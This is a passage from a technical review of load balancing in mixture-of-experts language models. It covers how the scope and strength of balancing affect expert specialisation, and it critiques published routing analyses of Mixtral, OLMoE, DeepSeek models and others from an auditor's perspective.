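| 15 billion, 400 billion tokens | Loss | 16 sequences: 5.778 | 512 sequences: 5.603 |
| 43 billion, 120 billion tokens | Loss | 8 sequences: 5.862 | 128 sequences plus running total: 5.779 |

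For the first model, a scope of 32 sequences gave a perplexity of 8.062, about four-fifths of the way from the narrow result to the wide one, which is close to what the two-domain example suggests. In the models trained with a balancing loss, widening the scope lowered perplexity by between 1.4 and 3 per cent. For comparison, when Qiu's team increased the number of experts per token from four to six, the experts did 50 per cent more computation, but perplexity improved less than it did from widening the scope from 2 sequences to 8. Wider scopes also improved most benchmark scores, though these results were noisier.

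A wider scope has more tokens than a narrow one, and the tokens are more varied. More tokens give a less noisy estimate of the load, which could help training by itself. To separate the two effects, the team pooled all the expert choices in the global batch, drew a random sample the size of one micro-batch, and calculated the counts from that. The sample had as few tokens as the narrow scope but the same mix as the wide one. Training this way gave a perplexity of 8.041, recovering 98 per cent of the wide scope's improvement. In a longer run, where the narrow scope was 2 sequences, the shuffled sample recovered 91 per cent. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from the more varied mix of tokens.

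The team also tested whether weakening the loss over 4 sequences would work as well as a wider scope. Lowering the weight from 0.008 to 0.004 improved perplexity from 8.167 to 8.154, which closed a tenth of the gap, and lowering it to 0.001 gave 8.159. A wider scope allows unevenness specifically within sequences, whereas a weaker loss allows more of every kind, including unevenness that leaves experts undertrained.

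To measure specialisation, Qiu's team ran held-out text from several domains through the models and recorded the share of tokens routed to each expert. In the smallest model, an even load would be 6.25 per cent of tokens per expert. With micro-batch balance, the shares were nearly equal on English literature. A few experts received somewhat more tokens on code and mathematics, but none received more than 15 per cent. With global balance, many experts received more than 20 per cent on mathematics.

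Under global balance, three kinds of Chinese text also shared many of their busy experts, while code used almost entirely different ones. General English instructions had fewer very busy experts, perhaps because they cover more subjects. The chosen experts' scores had a higher total in every layer than under micro-batch balance, so the router's preferences were also stronger. This fits the gradient in the Model B example, where the per-sequence loss pushes against any strong preference shared across a whole domain.

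### Changing the scope during training

A model's developers may change the scope partway through, for instance when they move to a larger cluster. Qiu's team tried this with the 3.4-billion-parameter model in runs of 100,000 steps:

| Scope in sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 7.383 |
| 2, then 512 from step 50,000 | 7.322 |
| 2, then 512 from step 30,000 | 7.297 |
| 2, then 512 from step 10,000 | 7.283 |
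| 512 throughout | 7.199 |
| 512, then 2 from step 50,000 | 7.373 |

Switching to the wide scope after only a tenth of training recovered just over half of the improvement. The team argues that routers settle early, so a later change of scope can't fully undo the first arrangement. The last row complicates this explanation, because fifty thousand steps of global balance left almost no advantage once the model had spent the rest of training under micro-batch balance. Early routing apparently persists when the constraint loosens, but not when it tightens.

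It is therefore especially important for an auditor to know the balancing scope used near the end of training, which may differ from the one a paper describes for the main run. The team reported only losses and perplexities for the switched models, so we can only guess how much domain specialisation survived.

Widening the scope to global balance also made the 43-billion-parameter model train 5.8 per cent more slowly, mainly because loads were uneven within individual devices' batches. Adding a micro-batch loss at 1 per cent of the main loss's weight reduced the slowdown to 2.6 per cent and kept about four-fifths of the improvement in perplexity. A weak loss over single sequences, like the one in DeepSeek-V3, therefore need not cancel the effect of a wide main scope.

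Qiu acknowledges that the team studied only language pretraining and analysed specialisation mainly through selection frequencies, without more rigorous validation. These frequencies do not show whether the experts selected more often for code would process prose any differently.

### DeepSeek-V3's comparison

DeepSeek-V3's developers independently reached a similar conclusion by comparing expert loads in their two 16-billion-parameter models on separate domains of the Pile, a public collection of text. Loads differed more between domains in the model with batch-wide biases than in the model with balancing losses, one of which covered each sequence separately.

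This pair of models differs in both method and scope, so the comparison alone can't show which one matters. The developers therefore built a third option, a balancing loss over the whole batch, and tuned it to give about the same batch balance as the biases:

| Model size | Loss over each sequence | Biases over the batch | Loss over the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2.258 | 2.253 | 2.253 |
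| 3 billion parameters | 2.085 | 2.080 | 2.080 |

The table gives validation losses, where lower is better. Changing the scope of the loss closed the whole gap, and replacing the loss with biases gave no further improvement. A difference of 0.005 is only about half a per cent in perplexity, but it is the same at both sizes. The table measures prediction, and is only indirect evidence about specialisation because the developers gave domain loads for just the original pair.

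They also point out that a model trained with batch balance can have a very uneven load after training if users send it mostly one kind of text. DeepSeek-V3's serving system handles this by running extra copies of busy experts. An auditor with load logs from such a system has to add up the load on all copies of an expert before calculating that expert's share.

### The MoE Routing Testbed

Nobody knows how a router should divide the tokens of ordinary text. Falke and colleagues at Amazon used a testbed for which they knew a good division in advance, since each of its eight languages could fill four of the 32 experts. They chose German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic because languages in different scripts share few tokens.

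They checked this division by building a reference router. To do this, they trained a small classifier to predict the language from one token at a time, since a classifier given the neighbouring tokens would label even a comma correctly. It was right 79 per cent of the time. The half of the tokens that it labelled correctly with the most confidence counted as language-specific. The reference router restricted these tokens to their language's four experts and let all other tokens use any expert.

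This router predicted text better than every learned router in the study. But when Falke and colleagues restricted all tokens by language, prediction was worse than with learned routing. Complete separation by domain is therefore a poor standard for auditing a router, even on a corpus designed for such separation. Digits and punctuation seem to be better handled by shared experts.

Routing purity is the largest share of an expert's tokens that comes from a single language, averaged over all experts. Because the eight languages are equally common, a router that ignored language would have a purity of about 12.5 per cent.

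Falke and colleagues define expert utilisation differently from the papers in the first section:

$$\text{utilisation} = \sum_{i=1}^{E} \min\left(f_i, \frac{1}{E}\right)$$

For four experts with loads of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, capping each load at the even share of 25 per cent and adding the results gives 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.80. The remaining 0.20 is the share of assignments that would have to move to other experts to make the load even.

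Falke and colleagues trained 98 small models, each with one mixture-of-experts layer and 270 million parameters. They varied the method and strength of balancing, as well as its scope, which ranged from one sequence to all 64 in the batch. Each sequence held only one language. They tried a balancing loss, biases, balanced assignment (which gives every expert exactly the same number of tokens) and Sinkhorn routing (which repeatedly rescales the scores until the load is approximately even).

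With a scope of one sequence, the trade-off between purity and utilisation was almost linear, and a weaker loss gave purer experts but a less even load. With wider scopes, models could have both high purity and high utilisation, as expected from the algebra for equally common languages. The choice among the four methods mattered much less than the scope.

Models that did well on both measures also predicted the Wikipedia text better, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between a combined score and the validation loss. When Falke and colleagues trained the same 98 configurations on Dolma3, the correlation between the testbed score and the Dolma3 loss was only −0.28. At this size, validation loss on ordinary text is a weak guide to how well a balancing configuration lets experts specialise.

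#### Token dropping

These results are for models that drop no tokens. A capacity limit undermines the benefit of a wide scope because it applies to the tokens on one device, which may all be in the same language. If all 8,192 tokens of a Thai sequence went to the four Thai experts, each would receive 8,192 tokens, against an even share of 1,024. With a capacity factor of 1.25, each could process 1,280 and would drop the other 84 per cent. The capacity factor would have to be 8 to avoid dropping any.

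Falke and colleagues found that stricter capacity limits lowered the highest purity any configuration reached. Under these limits, strong balancing over a small scope gave the best predictions, because only that kept each device within its limit. An auditor of a model with a tight capacity limit should therefore expect little domain specialisation, even if the documentation describes balancing over the global batch.

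#### Larger models with equal utilisation

To test whether the effect of scope holds at a larger size, Falke and colleagues trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of Dolma3. Each model had 128 experts per mixture-of-experts layer and k = 4. The loss coefficient was the same for all of them, but the scope was 4, 16 or 64 sequences. Utilisation was about 0.96 in every model, so moving about 4 per cent of the assignments would have evened out the load. Validation loss still improved clearly as the scope widened.

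Falke and colleagues did not measure routing purity for these models, which needs the testbed's labelled tokens. They infer better specialisation because the improvement was largest on scientific papers and mathematics, and smaller on general web text. This is reasonable, though specialised text might also respond more to any improvement in training. The result gives firmer support for caution about load tables, because three models with nearly the same utilisation differed in quality for a reason that the utilisation figure doesn't capture.

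Specialisation also varies with depth. In an eight-layer version of the testbed, with experts in half the layers, purity was low in the first mixture-of-experts layer for every configuration and highest in the last. Utilisation in the last layer was also very high for every model. Kim, Lee and colleagues also saw routing information rise with depth in their 155-billion-parameter model. An auditor who averages over layers, or examines only an early one, could miss much of the specialisation that a wide scope allows.

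### What a stronger loss removes

At a fixed scope, the coefficient determines how much of the constraint the router actually satisfies. Hou and Yurtsever tested this in a variant of the experiment in the previous section, in which they trained the released OLMoE model on code straight away, without the stage on mixed text. The first perplexity column is for held-out code and the second for text like OLMoE's earlier training data:

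| Balancing during code training | MaxVio | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, coefficient 0.01 | 4.43 | 2.19 | 7.21 |
| Loss, 0.08 | 2.30 | 2.22 | 7.32 |
| Loss, 0.4 | 0.95 | 2.25 | 7.60 |
| Loss, 0.8 | 0.60 | 2.27 | 7.77 |
| Loss, 4 | 0.23 | 2.29 | 8.38 |
| Biases, proportional step | 0.90 | 2.19 | 7.39 |

Every increase in the coefficient made the load more even and both kinds of prediction worse. Mutual information between expert and domain also fell. After the code training, it was 0.137 nats without balancing and 0.110 with a coefficient of 0.01, and Hou and Yurtsever found that it was lower still at 0.08 and 0.4. The same ordering held when they trained on mixed text first.

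Differences of this size are well above what chance in the test text would produce. Shuffling the domain labels gave 0.0007 nats, and when the researchers resampled the texts, the 95 per cent intervals were narrower than 0.006. But resampling doesn't capture variation between training runs, and the researchers used only one random seed for this experiment.

The balancing loss can also be too weak to keep experts in use. Hou and Yurtsever also trained smaller models from scratch, first on books and then on code. With a coefficient of 0.0001, 16 per cent of experts ended up dead, and 43 per cent received less than a quarter of their fair share. With 0.01, both figures were well under 1 per cent. Oddly, 0.0001 also gave the lowest perplexity of the coefficients they tried. But these runs used only about a billion tokens, with one domain per stage, and losing so many experts might have done more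 harm in a longer run on varied text. There is a hint of this in Qiu's results, where prediction was slightly worse with a weight of 0.001 than with 0.004.

The size of the bias step is a less useful guide to balancing strength than a loss coefficient. Falke and colleagues found that changing the step size within a certain range made no difference to balance, and that balancing soon stopped working outside that range. An auditor can therefore learn more from the final load and the centred biases than from the step size in a training recipe.

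### Losses and biases at equal scope

Three comparisons suggest that the balancing method matters little once the scope is wide. DeepSeek-V3's developers got identical validation losses with biases and with a batch-wise balancing loss. In the testbed, the two methods gave similar purity and utilisation when balancing over 64 sequences. In Qiu's models, balancing over 512 sequences gave a perplexity of 8.038 with the balancing loss and 8.080 with biases. The bias-balanced models also used a sigmoid router instead of a softmax, which may account for some of the difference.

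Over 4 sequences, however, the biases did much worse than the loss, with a perplexity of 8.521 against 8.167, probably because each update changes a bias by a fixed step. Suppose one of the testbed's experts handled all the Thai tokens and nothing else, and the software updated its bias after every single-language batch. The expert would have too few tokens in seven batches out of eight and too many in the eighth. Its bias would go up seven times and down once, by the same amount each time, even though its average load was exactly right. The bias would keep rising until the expert took on tokens from other languages.

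A step proportional to the error avoids this. Measured in fair shares, the Thai expert's error is +1 in each of the seven batches where its load is zero and −7 in the one batch where its load is eight times its fair share, so the corrections cancel. If each step is small, a proportional rule therefore behaves as though its scope extended over many batches. Falke and colleagues tested biases only at the widest scope, so the testbed provides no evidence on narrower scopes.

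Scope helps to explain why Hou and Yurtsever's results seem to contradict the view that the method matters little. On mixed text, their biases balanced the load far better than the loss did and still left slightly more routing information. Each batch held only 8 sequences of 4,096 tokens. The bias update used counts from all 8, but the paper doesn't specify whether the loss pooled counts across the four processors. If each processor calculated its own loss, the loss's scope was probably 2 sequences or fewer.

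Even with the same 8 sequences, a balancing loss and a slowly changing bias would affect specialisation differently. In Model B, a batch with more code than prose overloads experts 1 and 2, and the loss pushes the batch's code tokens away from them. A batch with more prose pushes code back toward them but contains fewer code tokens, so the two effects don't cancel and code gradually spreads out. A bias shifts all tokens alike, and its increases and decreases can cancel between batches. A small batch should therefore reduce specialisation more with a loss than with a slowly changing bias, and this difference should shrink as batches grow.

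The two studies are compatible because Falke and colleagues claim only that the methods perform similarly when the scope is wide enough, and Hou and Yurtsever did not test a wide scope. The testbed is more useful for choosing between explanations of a model's routing because it holds the scope fixed, although its models are tiny. Hou and Yurtsever's models are closer to ones that people use, but their batch of 8 sequences is far smaller than the 15,360 used in most of DeepSeek-V3's training.

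When models train on code alone, a wider scope adds no variety. Biases left 0.074 nats of routing information, against 0.110 for a loss with a coefficient of 0.01, but they also nearly removed the imbalance, while the loss left MaxVio at 4.29 on the test text. When Hou and Yurtsever set the biases to zero, MaxVio rose to 4.14 and the information to about 0.110, so at similar levels of imbalance the weights from the two methods contained almost the same routing information. Models that had first trained on mixed text kept slightly more information with biases.

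The choice of test text also affects how much specialisation is measured. About half of the information that the biases removed during code training concerned code, and the rest concerned the other six domains, because an expert's bias applies to every token. An auditor could therefore find weaker specialisation for mathematics, for example, in a model balanced only on code.

### Expert overlap in fine-tuning

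Fine-tuning data is often narrow too. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* that the balancing loss is especially harmful at this stage. By their account, the loss sends tokens to unsuitable experts, which then learn from the same kinds of token and become more alike. The choice of expert then matters less, so the router's scores flatten and the balancing loss influences routing even more.

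They fine-tuned three models of about 16 billion parameters and measured expert overlap. For each data point, they found its nearest neighbours in the model's internal representations and calculated the share that belonged to a different expert. A value of 0 means neighbouring points always share an expert. If experts were assigned at random, the value would be close to 1 in a layer with many experts, so overlap must also be compared with the value expected by chance.

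Guo and colleagues report cutting overlap by up to 45 per cent by adding two losses to the balancing loss. One penalises the experts that process a token for producing similar outputs, and the other rewards variation in the routing scores. Because they kept the balancing loss, this reduction doesn't measure the harm from balancing. With all three losses, overlap fell below 0.3, while MaxVio followed almost the same course as with the balancing loss alone. So in these models, much of the overlap could be avoided without making the load less even.

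Their direct comparison between training with only the balancing loss and training with none of the three losses is harder to use. They conclude that the balancing loss increased overlap between experts and made routing more uniform, but the numbers they report in the text give the model with that loss better-separated experts and more varied routing scores. They may have swapped the two models when reporting those numbers, since their other results favour the conclusion. On the downstream tasks, models trained with none of the losses generally did better than those trained with only the balancing loss. Load was much less even without the balancing loss. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MaxVio settled at 6.14 without it and 2.48 with it.

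The paper defines the balancing loss over the tokens in a sequence in one place and over the tokens in a sequence or batch in another, so the scope of the loss is uncertain. Guo and colleagues also grouped their training data by domain, such as mathematics or code, so even a wide scope may not have protected specialisation.

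## Published routing analyses and their rival explanations

The experiments on balancing scope compared models that differed in a known setting, but an auditor of a released model usually has only that model and an incomplete account of its training. Several explanations can therefore fit the same routing statistics. Published analyses of Mixtral, OLMoE and a "standing committee" of experts reached quite different conclusions about specialisation, and balancing makes all of their findings harder to interpret.

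### Mixtral: similar loads on every subject

Mixtral 8x7B has 32 layers with eight experts each, and each layer sends a token to two experts (k = 2). In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) looked for experts that specialised in subjects such as mathematics, biology or philosophy. They ran validation text from the Pile through the model and plotted each expert's share of the assignments in the first, middle and last layers. An even share would be 12.5 per cent.

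At all three depths, the shares were very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of synthetic mathematics problems had a marginally different pattern, mainly in the first and last layers. Jiang and colleagues concluded that routing follows syntax more closely than subject. In code, for example, indentation tokens always went to the same experts.

"Mixtral of Experts" also reports how often two neighbouring tokens had the same first-choice expert. With eight experts, uniform random assignment would give 12.5 per cent. The figure was about 14 per cent in the first layer, but 24 to 28 per cent in the middle layer, depending on the domain. Uneven load can raise this figure by itself, because two random draws match more often when a few experts are popular. But uneven load alone would produce 28 per cent only if the coefficient of variation of load across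 the eight experts were about 1.1, and Muennighoff and colleagues later found Mixtral's experts close to their even share in every layer and domain. So the routing depends on the text, even though the load tables for different subjects look alike. Mixtral resembles Model C in this respect, which routes by token type.

Jiang and colleagues do not describe a balancing loss, its coefficient or its scope. They say only that distributing the work evenly is essential when experts are spread over several processors. Mixtral's developers very likely used some form of balancing, since models trained without any tend to collapse, but that is an inference.

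Qiu later suggested that the lack of specialisation by subject may come from balancing over micro-batches, which would even out the load within each domain. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) gives the same explanation for early training frameworks, such as the one behind OpenMoE, and contrasts them with Qwen3, whose balancing loss uses counts from the global batch. Neither source establishes whether Mixtral's developers balanced over micro-batches.

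The other proposed cause is sparse upcycling, in which developers copy the feed-forward network of an ordinary (dense) model once for each expert, add a new router and continue training. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's experts began as copies from Mistral 7B, which limited how far they could diverge. They cite a 2023 item by Tianle Cai for the copying, but elsewhere they say only that Mixtral "reportedly" used upcycling. Jiang and colleagues confirm that the two models have the same architecture apart from the experts. Upcycling would require this similarity, but the similarity doesn't show that Mixtral was upcycled.

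Muennighoff and colleagues tested upcycling on their own model with eight experts and k = 2. A model trained from scratch caught up with the upcycled one after about 500 billion tokens and began to overtake it at around 600 billion. This supports their view that starting from a dense model eventually limits the upcycled model, but the comparison covered only prediction and benchmark scores and did not examine routing.

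The two causes could also work together. In Mixtral's formula, the weights of the two chosen experts add up to one, so if all eight experts start as identical copies, the layer's output is the same whichever two the router picks. The prediction loss then gives the router no gradient, and any balancing loss would be the main influence on routing until the experts diverged.

A third possibility is that the Pile's subsets are the wrong categories. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeats the analysis on a newer model, using about 10 million tokens from 16 subsets, and again finds that experts don't line up with the subsets. It suggests that an expert's real domain may cut across the subsets or depend on syntax. If so, Mixtral's flat load tables are weak evidence about specialisation, whether or not the model was trained with load balancing.

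### OLMoE: clear differences despite a balancing loss

Muennighoff and colleagues calculated the share of each domain's tokens routed to each expert in OLMoE and Mixtral. If tokens were spread evenly, each expert would receive 12.5 per cent of them in OLMoE and 25 per cent in Mixtral. Mixtral's experts stayed close to 25 per cent in every domain, but many of OLMoE's were far above or below their baseline on arXiv papers and GitHub code. The first expert in OLMoE's first layer received nearly 100 per cent of the arXiv tokens. The load was much more even on C4, a general web crawl.

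They also measured vocabulary specialisation, the share of a token's occurrences that have a particular expert as first choice. Some results for the layer they call layer 7 are striking:

| Expert | Examples of input tokens, with the share going to this expert |
|---|---|
| 37 | Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Christmas (100% each) |
| 43 | Armenian (100%), Iraq (95%), Lebanon (90%) |
| 7 | Jesus (98%), pray (81%), Holy (80%) |
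| 3 | brother (91%), daughter (78%), father (72%) |

If first choices were random, the figure would be 1.6 per cent. These are the strongest examples from each expert's list, and a token needed only ten appearances to qualify, so some of the 100 per cent values may come from only a few documents. Even so, the lists are too coherent to be accidental. Vocabulary specialisation was higher in later layers, where it depended more on the predicted token than on the input token.

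OLMoE's developers disclosed far more about training than Mixtral's. They trained the model from scratch, without dropping tokens, using a balancing loss with a coefficient of 0.01. They define the loss over "one batch" but don't specify whether the 256 processors pooled their counts of tokens per expert. Each batch had 1,024 sequences, or four per processor, so the loss could have been computed over as few as four sequences at a time.

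A model trained this way can still have an expert that receives nearly every arXiv token, partly because arXiv supplied only 21 billion of the 4,060 billion training tokens, or 0.5 per cent. General web pages supplied 95 per cent, so requiring an even overall load mostly constrains how web text is routed. An expert with an even load processes 12.5 per cent of all tokens. If it takes every arXiv token, it can keep that load by processing 12.0 per cent of the remaining tokens instead of 12.5, a difference too small to notice in a load table.

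Muennighoff and colleagues call this expert "nearly 100% specialized", meaning that it receives nearly all arXiv tokens. But if its overall load is even, arXiv can make up only about 4 per cent of the tokens it processes.

The balancing loss itself differed between corpora after pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula uses shares of tokens, which add up to 8 when k = 8, so an exactly even load would give a loss of 8:

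| Text | Balancing loss before multiplying by 0.01 | Divided by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| C4 web crawl | 9.09 | 1.14 |
| Instruction data | 12.22 | 1.53 |
| GitHub code | 13.85 | 1.73 |
| Wikipedia | 14.48 | 1.81 |

Values this far above 8 prove that the load was uneven on code and Wikipedia, though a value near 8 wouldn't prove that it was even. Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up less than 0.1 per cent of the training data, so their uneven load hardly affected the total.

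Rarity is not the whole explanation if the load-balancing loss was really computed over four sequences. An arXiv paper would make up a quarter or more of the tokens in that scope, and whenever one appeared, the loss would push its tokens away from the expert they were usually routed to. Qiu's models with micro-batch balancing had no expert with nearly so strong a preference. Either OLMoE's effective scope was wider, or routing arXiv text to that expert improved prediction enough to outweigh the penalty, and the published description is consistent with both.

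Some of the differences between domains may also come from vocabulary. Expert 3, which takes family words, is one of the three busiest experts in its layer on books, where such words are common. In Model C, if punctuation made up 40 per cent of code but 10 per cent of prose, the punctuation expert would have loads of 40 and 10 per cent without responding to subject matter. Muennighoff and colleagues regard domain and vocabulary specialisation as closely linked.

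The developers also tried fine-tuning OLMoE on instructions without the balancing loss. The measured loss fell slightly on the instruction data, from 12.22 to 12.16, and rose on GitHub from 13.85 to 14.85. They attribute the small changes to routing that had settled early. After 1 per cent of pretraining, up to about 60 per cent of expert choices already matched the final model's. The paper leaves unclear whether the released instruction model was adapted with the balancing loss, because the main text describes adaptation without it and an appendix describes adaptation with it.

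OLMoE shows that experts can specialise by domain even when a model is trained with a balancing loss. It doesn't explain why Mixtral's experts don't, because the two models differ in the number of experts, the training data, possibly the initialisation, and probably the balancing.

### The "standing committee"

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about OLMoE in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They report that in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small group of experts receives most of the gate mass regardless of subject.

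The study grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, into nine domains. It recorded the routing weights at the last token of each question's prompt, then averaged them within each domain to rank the experts. An expert was a candidate if it ranked in the top k in more than 80 per cent of domains, or at least eight of the nine. The committee consists of the candidates that no other candidate beats on both average rank and stability of rank.

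Committees had one to five experts. The most dominant committee, in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, had four experts and 70.5 per cent of the mass. Any two domains shared most of their top k experts. In OLMoE, the average overlap corresponds to sharing between seven and eight of the top eight experts, compared with one expected by chance.

The committee holds more than half of the routing mass in 15 of 90 layers, and in none of OLMoE's 16. These results are weaker than the abstract's claim that the committee consistently captures the majority of routing mass.

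Much of the apparent concentration also follows from top-k routing. If the same k of E experts served every question with equal weights, c of them would hold c/k of the mass, and the Gini coefficient would be 1 − k/E. That is 0.875 for OLMoE, 0.906 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.938 for Qwen3, close to the reported averages of 0.896, 0.921 and 0.947. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that larger pools of experts amplify the dominance of a few, but Qwen3's higher value is about what the formula gives for a model that chooses 8 of 128. Top-k routing does not explain why these models send nearly every MMLU question, at its last token, to nearly the same k experts, even though all three normally train with some form of balancing.

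#### Mass and counts

Gate mass can be uneven when counts are even, so perhaps the committee members process an ordinary number of tokens but with large weights. A simple bound rules this out. With an even load, each expert processes k/E of the tokens. If each token's weights add up to one, an expert's share of the mass can't exceed its share of the tokens, so c experts can hold at most ck/E:

| Model and layer | Committee size | Reported mass | Equal weights, same k experts every time | Most that even counts allow |
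|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 19 | 4 | 70.5% | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 33 | 5 | 67.0% | 62.5% | 31.3% |
| OLMoE, 16 | 3 | 44.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The reported mass exceeds the bound in all 90 layers, so the counts on these tokens must be uneven too. With real weights, even counts would probably produce less mass than the bound allows. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) reports that in three multimodal models the top-ranked expert received an average weight of no more than 0.5.

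#### Test text and training text

The test text is a much better explanation. Multiple-choice prompts often end in the same words, such as a request for the answer, and the model must then produce a letter. Wang, Xu and colleagues don't give their template, so this is an inference, but if every prompt ended alike, they measured how one token is routed in one situation. Given OLMoE's vocabulary specialisation, similar routing would be expected. Such tokens are also a tiny fraction of the training data, so balancing hardly constrains their routing. For the same reason, OLMoE can have a committee on MMLU and a fairly even load on C4, and one expert can receive nearly all of arXiv.

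Wang, Xu and colleagues checked whether the result depends on MMLU by repeating the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages, divided into four language groups. They again found small committees, with 12 to 66 per cent of the mass in the 14 layers they report. But only 8 of the 32 members of the MMLU committees in those layers were also on the web-text committee for the same layer. Chance would give about one shared member, so a few experts do seem to be broadly useful. Still, the committees are hard to describe as domain-invariant when three-quarters of their members change with the type of text.

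Membership also depends on k. When Wang, Xu and colleagues ran OLMoE with k = 6 instead of 8, only 39 per cent of the original members remained. With k = 4, only 17 per cent remained.

Another doubt comes from a filter they applied before forming the committees, which kept only domains whose routing weights formed a compact cluster, clearly separate from those of other domains. If all nine domains passed, routing weights did differ by domain, even if the lists of top experts did not. *Specialization through Collaboration*, by Tang, Zhang and colleagues, also studies groups instead of single experts, but it describes several semantically coherent groups, not one shared core.

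#### Weak balancing

Weak balancing could contribute, but it can't easily account for concentration on this scale. When Hou and Yurtsever continued training OLMoE on mixed text with an ordinary balancing loss, the busiest expert carried about 1.9 times the mean load. In the committee analysis, one expert in OLMoE's first layer holds 21.5 per cent of the mass, nearly 14 times an even share. The scope of balancing matters for Qwen3, because balancing over the global batch, as *Seeing but Not Thinking* describes it, can be strict overall without constraining the load on exam questions.

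An auditor could test this directly by measuring the committee members' load over all tokens of a large general corpus. If that load is still several times the average, balancing failed. If it is close to average, the members specialize in something that MMLU prompts have in common.

#### Does balancing work against the model's natural tendency?

Wang, Xu and colleagues also suggest that balancing losses may work against a model's "natural optimization path" and so limit its performance. But they studied finished models and acknowledge that they didn't examine training. Every model in their sample formed committees, and the sample included no model trained without balancing for comparison.

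When Muennighoff and colleagues trained OLMoE without a balancing loss, routing collapsed and prediction got worse, so a model trained without balancing can learn poor routing. They also tested making one of 32 experts a shared expert, a generalist that processes every token, while holding computation per token constant. This model performed slightly worse than the one with 32 ordinary experts. They think this is because sharing an expert removed almost 90 per cent of the possible combinations of experts.

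Balancing probably does have a cost, although the committee measurements are not evidence of it. Muennighoff and colleagues see merit in some experts being active more often than others, as long as the model learns this itself, and they note that a balancing loss makes that difficult. Hou and Yurtsever's models predicted better once they set the balancing biases to zero.

Wang, Xu and colleagues also switched off committee members in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. The share of correct MMLU answers fell from 39 per cent to 12, 9 and 3 per cent in three representative layers, and the share of questions without an answer rose from 3 per cent to between 36 and 38. These experts clearly matter for the test, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the effect with that of switching off other, equally busy experts. In the layer with the lowest score, the model answered 62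 per cent of questions and got about one in twenty of those right, whereas guessing among four options would get one in four right. Many of the wrong answers may not have been valid choices, in which case the experts were needed to produce an answer in the right format, which is different from reasoning about the question.

### A few busy experts in DeepSeekMoE

Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Lens*, found concentration in DeepSeekMoE, another balanced model. It has 64 routed experts per layer with k = 6, plus two shared experts. Its developers trained it with two balancing losses, one for the load on experts and one for the load on devices.

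Chaudhari and colleagues used the same measure as Muennighoff and colleagues. Under even routing, each expert would have received 9.4 per cent of tokens. On English books, French reading-comprehension questions and school mathematics problems, a few experts received far more than that, and most showed little preference for the domain. A handful of experts accounted for more than half of the routing decisions.

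As in OLMoE, balancing allows such concentration if the busy experts differ between domains or the domains are rare in training. School mathematics problems and French questions are both narrow kinds of text. A claim that a few experts process most of the tokens is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which text was used and whether the same experts were busy each time.

They also argue that one expert nearly suffices. In some layers, the hidden state after adding only the top-weighted expert's output had a cosine similarity as high as 0.95 with the state after adding all six outputs. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) But both states include the same residual stream, the hidden state that the layer adds its output to. Suppose the residual stream has length 10, and two expert outputs of length 3 are at right angles to it and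 to each other. Adding each output separately to the residual stream gives two states with a cosine similarity of 100/109, or about 0.92, even though the outputs themselves have a similarity of 0.

The perplexity result doesn't have this problem. Using one routed expert instead of six raised perplexity by only 5 per cent, which suggests that the other five add little on these texts. The residual stream and the shared experts, which stayed active, may partly explain why the increase was so small, so it isn't clear how much the remaining routed expert contributes.

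### Uneven load without specialisation

An uneven load does not show that experts have specialised either. Routing collapse, for example, makes the load extremely uneven without any specialisation.

*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) is an unusually clear case because the experts' training was known in advance. The researchers combined Llama-2 7B, a general model, with three versions of it that had been separately specialised in mathematics, code and Wikipedia. The experts therefore differed from the start, and a router that recognised code should prefer the code expert for it.

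In the versions without load balancing, the mathematics expert dominated across domains. On a set of programming problems, the probability of choosing the code expert fell to zero in some models, so the expert with the most relevant training was dead. In the version with k = 2 and load balancing, the load was more uniform and the code expert dominated on code, so balancing made the routing match the experts' training better. An auditor who treated uneven load as a sign of specialisation would have ranked these models in the wrong order.

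The match was still imperfect. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the router favored the code and general experts, while on a second mathematics test it relied more on the mathematics expert. The router may have learned to use the code expert because code training helps with word problems, or it may have converged early on a choice that worked well enough. The routing probabilities alone don't show which explanation is right.

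An uneven load can also come from a slight, constant router bias toward some experts, even if the experts are identical, or from an unbalanced audit corpus. To identify the cause, an auditor needs the loads on several kinds of text and some evidence of what the experts compute.

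## Routing differences and functional differences between experts

Counting loads separately for each domain removes much of the distortion that balancing causes, but the counts still show only where tokens go. If a router sends code to one expert and prose to another, the two experts may still compute the same thing. To check, researchers have compared experts' outputs, examined the gradients that train them, and switched experts off.

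### How routing and function come apart

Sparse upcycling starts every expert as a copy of the same network, so it gives the clearest case of duplicate experts that receive different tokens. Suppose the router sends code to experts 1 and 2 and prose to experts 3 and 4, as in Model B. The routing mutual information is 1 bit, but swapping experts 1 and 3 while they are still identical would not change the model's output.

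The experts in an upcycled model start as copies and diverge only as they train on different tokens, as *Sparse Upcycling* (2022) explains. According to *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025), they diverge less easily if the original network has already trained on a lot of text, because each copy's weights are then close to optimal. An auditor could therefore find strong routing specialisation well before the experts differ much in function.

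Experts with different functions can also receive similar tokens. If two experts always process the same tokens, their loads match in every domain, however finely the auditor labels the text. One of them might still add information about grammar to the hidden state while the other adds information about the topic.

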